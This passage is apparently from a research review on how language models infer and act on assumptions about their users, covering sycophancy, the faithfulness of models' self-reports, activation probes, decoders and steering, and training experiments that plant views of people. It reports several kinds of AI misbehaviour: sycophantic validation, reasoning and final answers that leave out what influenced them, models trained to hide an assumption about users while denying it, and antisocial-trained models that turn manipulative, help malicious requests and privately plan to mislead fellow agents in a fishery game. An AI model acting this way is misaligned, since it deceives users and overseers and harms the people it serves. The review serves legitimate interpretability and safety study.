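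Assumption steering had fewer side effects than steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy. At its worst, direct steering reduced an automated score of reply quality by more than half, compared with about 10% for assumption steering. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions are a step in the process that produces sycophancy. The result is a good reason to prefer assumption steering as a tool, but a method can have fewer side effects without acting on the cause of sycophancy.

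### What people expect from an AI

Models may be sycophantic because they treat users as people treat each other, while users want something different from an AI. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 48 pairs of questions. One question in each pair was an implicit request for reassurance, such as "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying," and the other was a request for a specific critique. Participants chose whether a question called for informational support, esteem support (validation or encouragement) or emotional support.

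For the questions that sought reassurance, 94% of answers in the "human" condition were esteem or emotional support, compared with 58% in the "AI" condition. On 50 r/AmITheAsshole posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models gave these questions average validation-seeking scores above 0.72. Cheng and colleagues interpret these scores as closer to what people expect from each other.

However, participants in the two conditions answered different questions. In the AI condition, they imagined asking an AI system the question and said what support they would "primarily expect". In the human condition, they said what support the asker was "primarily seeking", and the wording didn't mention who would answer. Someone who calls their bank in a panic may be seeking reassurance but expect only information about their account. This difference could explain some or all of the 36-point gap, so the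 comparison alone doesn't show that people want less comfort from an AI.

A second comparison by Cheng and colleagues avoids this problem. Annotators rated the same nine assumptions for texts labeled either "message" or "user message to an AI". They gave higher ratings for information and practical help when the label mentioned an AI. The researchers don't describe a significant drop in ratings for emotional support.

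Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 228 people describe a personal situation, then randomly assigned each person to rate how important several kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. Participants rated emotional support 0.77 standard deviations more important from someone close than from an AI, and esteem support 0.64 standard deviations more important. Ratings of informational support did not differ significantly. This supports the claim that people want less comfort from an AI, but not the claim that they want more information from it. The people close to them were friends, partners and family, so the difference might be smaller for strangers on a forum.

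People can also choose something different from what they say they want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the one that affirmed their views. A model trained on such choices could correctly predict that comfort is popular, even among people who say they want something else from an AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that reported expectations may not match preferences.

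The researchers attribute the models' assumptions to training on conversations between people, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training data. Training on raters' preferences, which can also favor agreeable answers, might have produced the same assumptions.

### Whether the assumption is composed on request

A language model can write a plausible description of the author of almost any message. It may describe a user as wanting validation because a typical reader would, while its reply to that user depends on something else, such as a tendency to be polite. Saxena and colleagues report a similar gap in people with certain clinical profiles, who can identify what others believe but fail to use this to predict what those others will do.

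The main study's design makes the objection harder to answer because the assumption and the reply come in the same output. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to behave and then gave them a task similar to Asch's. Stated intentions correlated with sycophantic behavior at 0.47 within one conversation, but the correlation collapsed when the question and the task were in separate conversations. The models were describing their own intentions, but the same could be true of statements about users. A stated assumption might shape the reply that follows it, yet reveal little about replies in ordinary conversations, where the model isn't asked to state its assumptions.

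Researchers could check this by asking for the assumption in one conversation and collecting a reply to the same message in another. Cheng and colleagues collected assumptions separately in some of their simulated conversations and found similar trends over time, but this doesn't test whether the assumptions predict sycophancy. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) also reports a counterexample, in which a model retrained to expect bad intentions from users assumed more often that they sought validation, yet was the least sycophantic.

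Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose that a self-report should count as introspection only if it depends on something inside the model that can't be recovered from the input alone. They reexamined an experiment in which models had appeared to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. With labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than guessing.

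Nobody has shown that verbalized assumptions meet this standard. The probes' success with other models' statements suggests that the assumptions largely reflect the user's message. This matters less here than for a report about the model's own state, because an assumption about a user should depend on what the user wrote. Still, a researcher may learn little more from the statement than from another model's description of the same user.

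A model may fail to report information that its activations contain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of the base model's training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

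Wording is another source of error. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the framing can change what models report about their own state, even when that state stays the same.

### How faithful explanations are

Studies of written reasoning test a related question: whether models mention what influenced them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints that appealed to sycophancy, the rate across all models was 53.9%. These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and agreement between classifiers was particularly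 poor for the sycophancy hints.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of influences in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A model's final answer may therefore leave out influences that its reasoning mentions. Reading the reasoning as well as the stated assumption would help when the developer makes the reasoning available.

The best case for self-report comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The observers were other language models, which made each prediction with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

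gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than other models' explanations of the same answers, so they appear to contain a little information that the other models couldn't supply.

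The gain was smallest, at 6%, for moral dilemmas about unavoidable car accidents, which are probably the closest of the seven topics to a question about who was in the wrong. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues' results are a good reason not to dismiss self-reports, but also not to rely on a single one. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that the most capable models' stated probabilities were good measures of the beliefs they had inferred, but their questions weren't about what a user wanted.

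### The reply from steering

Cheng and colleagues answer the objection that models compose assumptions on request by arguing that the assumptions are useful for changing behavior. In the steering experiments, a direction learned from the stated assumptions changed how models answered. This is a good reply to the claim that the statements have nothing to do with behavior.

It's less clear what the directions represent. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models as they answered questionnaires about risk and played risky games. Directions based on descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed behavior in the games in none of 40. Directions based on the models' own choices changed behavior in all 16 tests, but had only weak effects on the questionnaire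 answers. An effect counted only if it was well outside the range produced by random directions.

The directions in the sycophancy study came from statements and did change behavior, possibly because the behavior was itself text. A direction that makes language more emotional would make a reply seem more validating, whatever the model assumed about the user. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar problem with directions based on instructions for the games. After they removed surface features such as cues about quantity, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained. Removing a general direction for emotional language from the assumption probes would show how much of their effect depends on tone.

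Cheng and colleagues also tested whether steering changes what a model states about the user, as it should if the statement and the reply depend on the same internal feature. The stated assumption shifted as expected for 17 of 27 probes on Llama 3.3 70B and 15 of 36 on Llama 3.1 8B. This is far more than chance would produce, so the statements have some connection to the steering directions. But for nearly half of the probes, asking the steered model about its assumption wouldn't have reliably revealed the change. One alternative is to train the probe on a model's choices instead of its statements.

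## Reading assumptions from a model's activations

A model's written reasoning often leaves out what it has inferred about a user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told two Claude Sonnet models who the user was and gave them tasks where this shouldn't have mattered. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, the models reported slightly less confidence that they could solve hard problems and graded answers slightly more harshly. Yet across all users, the models' reasoning mentioned recognizing the person in fewer than 1% of trials. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for such inferences directly.

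### Probes for a user's traits

Chen and colleagues' dashboard was an early step. To train their linear probes, they needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and the open model LLaMa2Chat write conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, level of education or social standing.

Two sets of probes were trained on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. The "reading" probes used activations from the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", added after the user's last message. The "control" probes used activations from the end of the user's own message, when the model was about to answer an ordinary request.

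For every trait, they then asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They used each set to steer the model toward two opposite values, such as male and female, and had GPT-4 judge which answer went with which value. By guessing, GPT-4 would be right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Social standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
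| Reading probes, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes, successful steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes, successful steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at recognizing the traits, but the control probes changed the answers more reliably. Steering also changed what the model presented as fact. Before steering, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked how to get to Hawaii. After Chen and colleagues steered it toward treating the user as having low social standing, it said there were no direct flights.

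The dashboard shows the model's reading of each trait beside the chat. Users can steer the model by fixing a trait at a chosen value. Chen and colleagues tried it with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, who appreciated seeing the readings and used them to expose biased answers.

These probes were trained to predict the traits assigned to the simulated users, which may differ from the traits the model assumed. The difference matters most when the model is wrong. For example, if the model takes a woman for a man, a probe trained on users' actual gender learns to output "woman", so the mistake doesn't show in the probe's output.

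### Learning from revealed beliefs

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), a study from the research organization Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues instead took their labels from the model's behavior. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model gives the euro rate and answers "Paris" when asked for "the capital", its replies reveal an assumption that the user is French.

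They built a large set of such cases and trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations:

1. They chose 80 traits, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value they generated system prompts (instructions that the model sees before the conversation) that gave it away, for instance by mentioning that the user exercises a few times a month.
2. They added a question from the user whose answer should depend on the trait, such as how many calories to eat per day.
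3. GPT-4.1-mini judged which value the model's replies assumed. The researchers kept an example only if the replies fitted the intended value, and fitted it better than replies written without the system prompt. This comparison was necessary because models have default assumptions, for example that a user is American.
4. They recorded the activations for the user's question and trained a copy of the model to answer plain-language questions about them, such as what the model believes the user's age group is. The copy never saw the system prompt itself, so it couldn't simply read the answer there.

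The filtering left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 for Llama 3.1 70B, about a fifth and a quarter of the original sets, respectively. It removed the examples in which the model assumed the wrong value, so the decoder learned only from correct assumptions. Only a test on other data can show whether the decoder also reads incorrect assumptions.

### Consistency and control

Choi and colleagues evaluate a decoder with two tests. The first, consistency, measures the share of conversations in which the decoder's answer matches the model's revealed belief. The second, control, checks whether the decoder has found something that affects behavior. The researchers change the activations until the decoder's answer changes, say from "female" to "male", and measure how often the model's replies then reveal the new value.

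They tested consistency on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with survey data about the users. At the end of each conversation, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and, separately, an obituary. They kept the conversations in which both texts implied the same gender, whether or not it was correct. They had to search for these two requests. When they asked for a story about the user, for instance, the main character was almost always female, whatever the user had written. They found no suitable requests for other traits or for the 70B model.

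The decoder named the user's actual gender in 61% of these conversations, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73%, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender did. The 73% figure is more relevant to finding assumptions, and it suggests that the decoder picked up some of the model's mistakes. But the decoder was wrong about the model's belief in more than a quarter of the conversations, even though the researchers had selected conversations in which the model's behavior was consistent.

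For the 70B model, the decoder named the user's actual gender 47% of the time, while asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the question format. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models directly may become less reliable as they become more capable. But all three figures are low. If nearly all users were men or women, always naming the more common gender would have been right at least about half the time.

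A decoder that read one middle layer named traits about as well as one that read every layer, but it gave less control over the model's replies. Adjusting all the layers changed the replies for most of the values the researchers tried. Adjusting only the middle layer until its decoder changed its answer had much less effect on the replies. One possible reason is that the procedure rewards any change that alters the decoder's answer, including changes that don't affect the rest of the network.

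A different kind of edit showed that the one-layer decoder could read an assumption accurately, even though it was a poor tool for changing it. Choi and colleagues found small sets of neurons, the network's basic units, that influenced which country the model assumed (14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea). As they strengthened the neurons for France, the model became more likely to put France in the user's biography, and both decoders' answers changed accordingly.

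### Declared traits and natural conversations

Most of the examples in this research state a trait almost outright, whereas real users reveal traits gradually, if at all. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They trained probes on messages that began with a declared trait and scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. For all three models tested, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored at least 0.70 on them. Some of the drop on natural conversations may come from the labels, which the researchers took from the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user instead of a declared trait.

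One method uses two identical copies of a model. The first copy reads a conversation, and researchers compress its activations into 128 numbers. They add these numbers to the activations of the second copy, which is given only a multiple-choice question about the user. They train the compression until the second copy gives the same answers the model gives after reading the conversation. The 128 numbers must then contain whatever information from the conversation those answers depend on.

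Steering Llama 3.1 8B with these numbers changed 78% of its answers about the chosen trait. Steering the uncompressed activations changed 21%, and a random direction of the same size changed 13%. But the edits weren't very precise, since they also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits. In Qwen3 8B, even steering in a random direction changed 27% of answers, so without that comparison, researchers could easily mistake a general disturbance for a change in one assumption.

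Most of these tests measured how the model describes the user when asked, which may differ from how it treats the user. But Holmov and colleagues also found that the intent a model infers affects whether it refuses a request.

Several of the 13 traits come closer to describing how a person might react, such as trust in AI, tolerance for AI errors, and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. An assistant that expects a user to tolerate errors is in effect assuming something about the user's next response. In all three models, though, the directions for trust, error tolerance, friendliness and good intentions were nearly the same. More than half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts, so these directions may mostly separate hostile prompts from ordinary chat. A researcher who steers a model along the "error tolerance" direction therefore can't tell which of the four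 assumptions caused the result.

The method also shows what a model assumes about an average user. In all three models, this default user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, and had good intentions, though only the good intentions came with high confidence.

### Turning activations into text

A decoder that answers questions in ordinary language is more flexible than a probe, which can find only the traits that researchers think to label. Choi and colleagues took this approach from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended it by training on about a million examples of several tasks, including predicting the text that came before or after a set of activations.

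One test used models that other researchers had trained to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender each model assumed more accurately than earlier methods of reading activations. The test is useful because the researchers know which assumption the training gave each model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, presents a method for reading activations without having to ask a question. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a written description. Another copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers, as ĥ, from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error, |h − ĥ|², so the description has to contain information about the activation.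 The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This tool helped trace a false assumption about users to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the point in the message where the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

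In this case the training data confirmed the description, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details in such descriptions, such as names that never appeared in the text. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words. The researchers could check only claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model inferred about its user. The describing model may also add its own guess about who would write such a message.

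The tone of an oracle's answer doesn't indicate how accurate it is. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles give plain answers with no sign of how certain they are. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which an oracle fails to report a concept present in the activations. A model may therefore have inferred that the user wants reassurance even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

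### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, moved from who the user is to what is happening in a conversation. They trained three kinds of linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B as it read dialogues in which one speaker tries to persuade another:

- whether the listener was persuaded
- whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility
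- whether the listener was high or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism)

GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each label. The researchers tested the probes on other synthetic dialogues and on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

On the synthetic dialogues, the outcome probe did poorly for most of the conversation and then separated the persuaded from the unpersuaded perfectly at the next-to-last turn. On the human conversations, it did best around the middle. Listeners usually announce their decision at these points, so the probe seems to recognize agreement or refusal after the listener expresses it, rather than predict how an argument will work. It could also mistake politeness for agreement. In one conversation, the estimated probability of persuasion fell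 when the listener refused to donate and rose again at "Have a nice day!"

A probe could also do well on the human test partly by distinguishing text written by GPT-4.1 from text written by people. Most of the original conversations ended in a donation, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write additional unsuccessful ones.

The probes predicted the personality trait of extraversion better than asking a language model did, but they did worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. For the type of appeal, GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly, so the researchers compared the probes with labels from a smaller model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The probes matched those labels more closely than Llama's answers to direct questions did, but this doesn't show that the probes or the labels were right.

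Jaipersaud and colleagues also found that persuaders' emotional appeals were associated with higher extraversion scores for listeners, and they suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to such appeals. But their analysis of the human conversations included only people who donated. Without the people who refused, it can't show whether extraverts donate more often after emotional appeals than after other appeals. Llama was also processing conversations between other speakers, so the probes can't show what a model assumes when it is trying to persuade someone itself.

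### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. A message that mentions retirement and grandchildren will probably leave some information about age in the activations, even if the model would give a teenager the same reply.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives a clear example of unused information. In each message, someone shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse. The opening sentence shows whether the person wants recognition or criticism, and the rest of the message is the same either way. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B distinguished the two wishes perfectly, even for phrasings it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that saw only which words appeared was right 48% of the time, no better than chance, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached at most 61% accuracy. The probe therefore wasn't relying on particular words or fitting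 noise.

But when people wanted recognition, the model gave it without unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Kwon raised this to 98% by steering the model along a direction that separated wanting recognition from wanting feedback. Three of the six models tested had this problem, while the other three gave recognition 82% to 93% of the time without steering. From the probe's result alone, a researcher would have concluded that all six treat people according to what they want.

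Steering also has to happen in the right place. In the 3B model, the probe was most accurate at layer 24, but Kwon's first attempt to steer there didn't work. Steering worked at layer 30, using a direction calculated by a different method. Kwon didn't test the two changes separately, so the layer may not be the whole explanation. If an intervention fails, the model may still use the information in another form or at another point.

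Even when steering changes the model's behavior as expected, the direction might represent only warm language, as might the probes trained on verbalized assumptions. Useful checks include comparing the results with those from random directions of the same size and directions for unrelated traits, and testing whether other behavior changes. In Kwon's experiment, strong steering could override an explicit request for criticism, so it did more than correct a neglected inference.

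### A probe for expected reactions

Almost all of these studies read activations to find out who the model thinks the user is, what it thinks the user wants or what it thinks has just happened in the conversation. They seldom look for assumed responses, the reactions a model expects to its own actions. A probe that detects that a user is elderly doesn't show whether the model expects elderly users to trust doctors more than other people do.

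Two recent studies come closer to reading a model's predictions of people's reactions from its activations. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) examined speech models that process a user's words as they hear them. When a user had said "tap", the middle layers already contained a prediction of "water". This predicts how the user will continue their own sentence rather than how they will react to the model. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle had models write the user's next message after the assistant's reply, to test whether the models encode anything about what follows. This study covers reactions, but it examines generated text rather than activations.

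A probe could test the effect of authority in the vaccination example. The researcher would first need a label for the probability the model assigns to a booking after each letter. As in Choi and colleagues' approach, this label should come from the model's behavior. For example, the researcher could offer the model a booking device with a known success rate and find the rate at which the model switches from sending the letter to using the device.

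The researcher would train the probe on letters that differ in travel distance, waiting time and wording but contain no endorsements. If the training letters included endorsements, the probe could learn to detect a professor's name instead of an expected booking. The researcher would record the activations after the model has read the letter but before any patient replies, so that the probe can't get the outcome from the patient's answer.

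The test would then use pairs of letters, one endorsed by a professor and the other by a layperson. With the probe's score v · h + b, the expected effect of authority is

(v · h_professor + b) − (v · h_layperson + b) = v · (h_professor − h_layperson)

If the scores are 0.62 and 0.50, the model predicts that the professor will add 12 percentage points. The researcher can compare this with the result of a real trial. For patients who distrust experts, the difference should shrink or reverse. If it stays the same, the probe is probably responding to the professor's title. The researcher could also write the rule as a sentence, such as "patients are more likely to follow a professor's advice", and use a truth probe to test whether the model represents it as true.

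Steering would show whether the model's choices depend on this expectation. Raising the expected chance of a booking by the same amount for both letters shouldn't change which letter the model chooses, because only the difference between the two chances matters. But it should make the model switch to the booking device only at a higher success rate. Raising the expectation only for the professor's letter should make the model choose that letter more often. If the choices change in these ways, but not when steering with random directions, a general preference for mentioning professors can't easily explain the result.

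If the probe finds nothing, the model may rank the letters without estimating how likely a booking is, make this estimate only when it has to choose between letters, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could record activations while the model chooses, try a more flexible decoder, and run the procedure on a model trained to predict a known effect of authority.

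## Experiments that train in a view of people

When a probe finds no expectation about people, it may have missed one, or the model may have none. Researchers can tell which only if they already know what the model learned about people, so they train copies of the same system on material that differs only in how it describes people, or with partners who behave differently. A sound detection method should then find the difference between the copies.

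The researcher knows what went into the training, but not everything the model learned from it. A model trained on thousands of reports about people who use AI to cheat might learn to expect cheating from its users, and might also learn to cheat itself.

### Agents that practiced with copies of themselves

In an early experiment of this kind, Carroll and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a plate. Both earn the same reward for every soup, so each has to anticipate what the other will do.

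Some agents trained by playing with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, which rewarded them for acting as if their partners would play as they do. Other agents trained with a simple program that imitated human players from recorded games.

Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agents that had practiced with the imitation scored significantly higher with people than the self-play agents did, doing better in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. The researchers also tested how well each agent's training partner predicted the human player's actions. The self-play agents' own policies predicted those actions poorly.

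Some of the failures show the false expectation directly. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. It waited for its human partner to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones.

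The imitation program also moved more randomly than a self-play partner, so practicing with it may have helped by exposing agents to more situations, whether or not it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because agents that practiced with a varied population of other agents still did badly with people. But they suggested that training one agent on many kitchens might recover much of the lost performance.

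Later work gives this suggestion some support. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners, which were self-play agents. It reports better coordination than earlier methods in tests that included games with 73 people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents to work with partners who follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only this method scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.045).

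Varying how training partners work doesn't help if they all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to earn rewards. Partners that maximize reward therefore all cook onions, and an agent that has practiced only with them spoils the plans of a person who prefers to make tomato soup. The paper proposes adding training partners whose preferences lead them to give up some reward. So an agent may not need recordings of people, but its training partners do have to behave in the kinds of ways people do.

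### Four descriptions of AI users

Kumar and colleagues carried out the most detailed experiment of this kind on language models. They asked whether a model's reading about AI users in general changes how it treats people. From public reports on AI use, they compiled 1,625 scenarios that each combined a field, a role and a task, such as a researcher using an AI assistant to survey a field. Another model then wrote news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents based on these scenarios. Each document had four versions, which attributed a different main motive to users:

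- **Prosocial:** helping other people
- **Self-advancing:** pursuing their own legitimate goals
- **Task-focused:** getting the job done
- **Antisocial:** exploiting other people

In the prosocial version of one policy brief, researchers use literature reviews to make findings accessible to the public, while in the antisocial version they use the reviews to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on each set of 12,358 documents.

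The models' answers reflected the descriptions in their training documents. Models trained on the antisocial documents endorsed the antisocial description of users in 98% of their answers, compared with 7% for the original model. Their answers also showed less trust in people in general, averaging 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.0 for the original. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed when they were told in a message that their training had included false information.

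The researchers also looked for the planted views in the models' activations. They trained a linear probe on the original model to distinguish true from false statements about cities and Spanish translations, then applied it to the trained models. Each model's own description of users scored as more true than the other three descriptions. Having read similar sentences many times is unlikely to explain the high scores alone, because negating a description lowered its score while leaving most of its words in place.

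A small amount of antisocial text changed the models' answers. When about 130 different antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, the models endorsed the antisocial description 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

### Suspicion toward people and devices

Kumar and colleagues tested whether these views affected behavior by having the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return. In some versions, the model first saw a record of the other player's past exchanges. A reciprocal record showed generous returns, and an exploitative one showed that the player had kept nearly everything.

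In another version, a random device set the amount returned. The device had the same record as the person, and the other player still received the rest. The table shows the average amount sent after a record of ten exchanges.

| Record and who determines the return | Original model | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal, a person | $6.2 | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Reciprocal, an AI user | $6.0 | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
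| Reciprocal, a random device | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Exploitative, a person | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative, a random device | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.19 |

The antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device with the same exploitative record. A general reluctance to part with money can't explain this difference, and neither can a forecast based only on the record, since the records were identical. A player who took the record at face value and wanted to make money would have sent nothing to either. The models may have treated the device's record as bad luck and the person's as a sign of character. They may also have withheld money to punish the person, which wouldn't require a forecast.

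The amounts sent are an inconsistent measure of trust. The prosocial models sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.3 after ten, when they had more evidence against the other player.

The antisocial models were also suspicious of ordinary requests. They attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. For requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, they did so 99% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other models. This rate did not fall when the user's earlier requests suggested good purposes. It did not rise when they suggested bad ones either, but it had almost no room to rise.

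### Equal forecasts, unequal transfers

In one version of the game, the prosocial and antisocial models made almost the same forecast but acted differently. The other player was an AI user with a record of ten reciprocal exchanges. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how much it would get back if it sent the full $10. The prosocial models forecast $14.9 on average and the antisocial models forecast $15.2. In the game, the prosocial models sent about $8.6 and the antisocial models sent $3.7.

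If returns rise in proportion to the amount sent, a return of $15 on $10 means that each dollar sent brings back $1.50. A model that sends everything then ends up with $15, while one that sends $3.7 ends up with

10 − 3.7 + 1.5 × 3.7 ≈ $11.9

By their own forecast, the antisocial models gave up about $3.

One explanation is that the models' choices depended on who else would gain. If the model sends $10 and gets $15 back, the other player keeps the remaining $15. A model with a low opinion of AI users may hold back money that would enrich them, even if it ends up with less itself. Results from a version in which the other player couldn't return anything offer some support for this. The antisocial models gave an average of $3.02 to a person and $0.87 to an AI user. But the results varied widely between copies of the model, and this test used a different set of prompts.

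The antisocial models may also have predicted the same average return but given more weight to the risk of getting nothing. Or they may have calculated the forecast from the record and chosen the amount in some other way. The trust game can't separate these explanations, because the amount sent depends on both beliefs and values. Comparing the person with a device that has a stated chance of a good return would help, but the device in this experiment had only a record.

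The models' forecasts also did not match their transfers when there was no record. The original model expected $11.30 back from an unfamiliar person if it sent $10, but it sent only $1.54. The antisocial models expected to lose money, with $9.73 coming back, but sent $3.47. Both the prosocial and the antisocial models sent more than the original in this version, so training on the documents probably changed how the models played the game in general. A researcher who compared only the amounts sent by the original and antisocial models would conclude that reading about exploitative users had made the model more trusting. Comparing the trained models with each other avoids this problem, and by that comparison the antisocial models were less trusting.

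Training changed the models' own behavior as well as their expectations of others. On a personality test, the antisocial models chose the answer typical of a manipulative person 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original. They also helped with more malicious requests than the original, although they suspected nearly everyone. In a simulated fishery, five agents had to limit their catches to preserve the stock. When an antisocial model replaced one of the agents, all 15 groups collapsed, and that model privately planned to mislead the others every time. The models had become more like the people described in the documents, so some of their behavior in the trust game may come from their own aims rather than from what they expect of others.

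### Controls and a second model

Kumar and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. A new set of antisocial documents, with most descriptions of the AI assistant's own behavior removed, produced the same beliefs about users and a similar difference in the trust game ($2.09 to an exploitative person and $9.35 to a device). Training on texts about misbehaving AI systems didn't produce those beliefs, and neither did training on texts about accidental misfortunes, which were also negative but in which no one was to blame. The beliefs therefore depended on what the documents said about people, and not only on their negative tone.

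When the researchers repeated the experiments with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the trained models' stated beliefs again matched their training documents. In two question formats, all 240 answers agreed with the description the model had been trained on. The prosocial models also sent more money to an unfamiliar person than the antisocial models did ($3.4 compared with $1.1).

However, the prosocial models predicted that an unfamiliar person would return $12.6, slightly less than the $13.2 that the antisocial models predicted. Lower predicted returns therefore can't explain why the antisocial OLMo models sent less.

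The Qwen result for the random device held only partly in OLMo. When the recipient had an exploitative record, the antisocial OLMo models sent $3.5 to the device and $1.5 to the person, so they still treated the two differently. In Qwen, the antisocial models had also sent the device more than the prosocial models did, which was the best evidence that their distrust applied only to people. In OLMo, the prosocial models sent the device more ($6.5), so a general reluctance to send money could account for part of the difference between the antisocial and prosocial models.

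### Learning which users reward bad advice

A model can also learn about people from their reactions rather than from descriptions of them. Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. In the most informative version, 98% of users rewarded sound advice and 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. A short background described each user as independent or as gullible and overly dependent on the chatbot.

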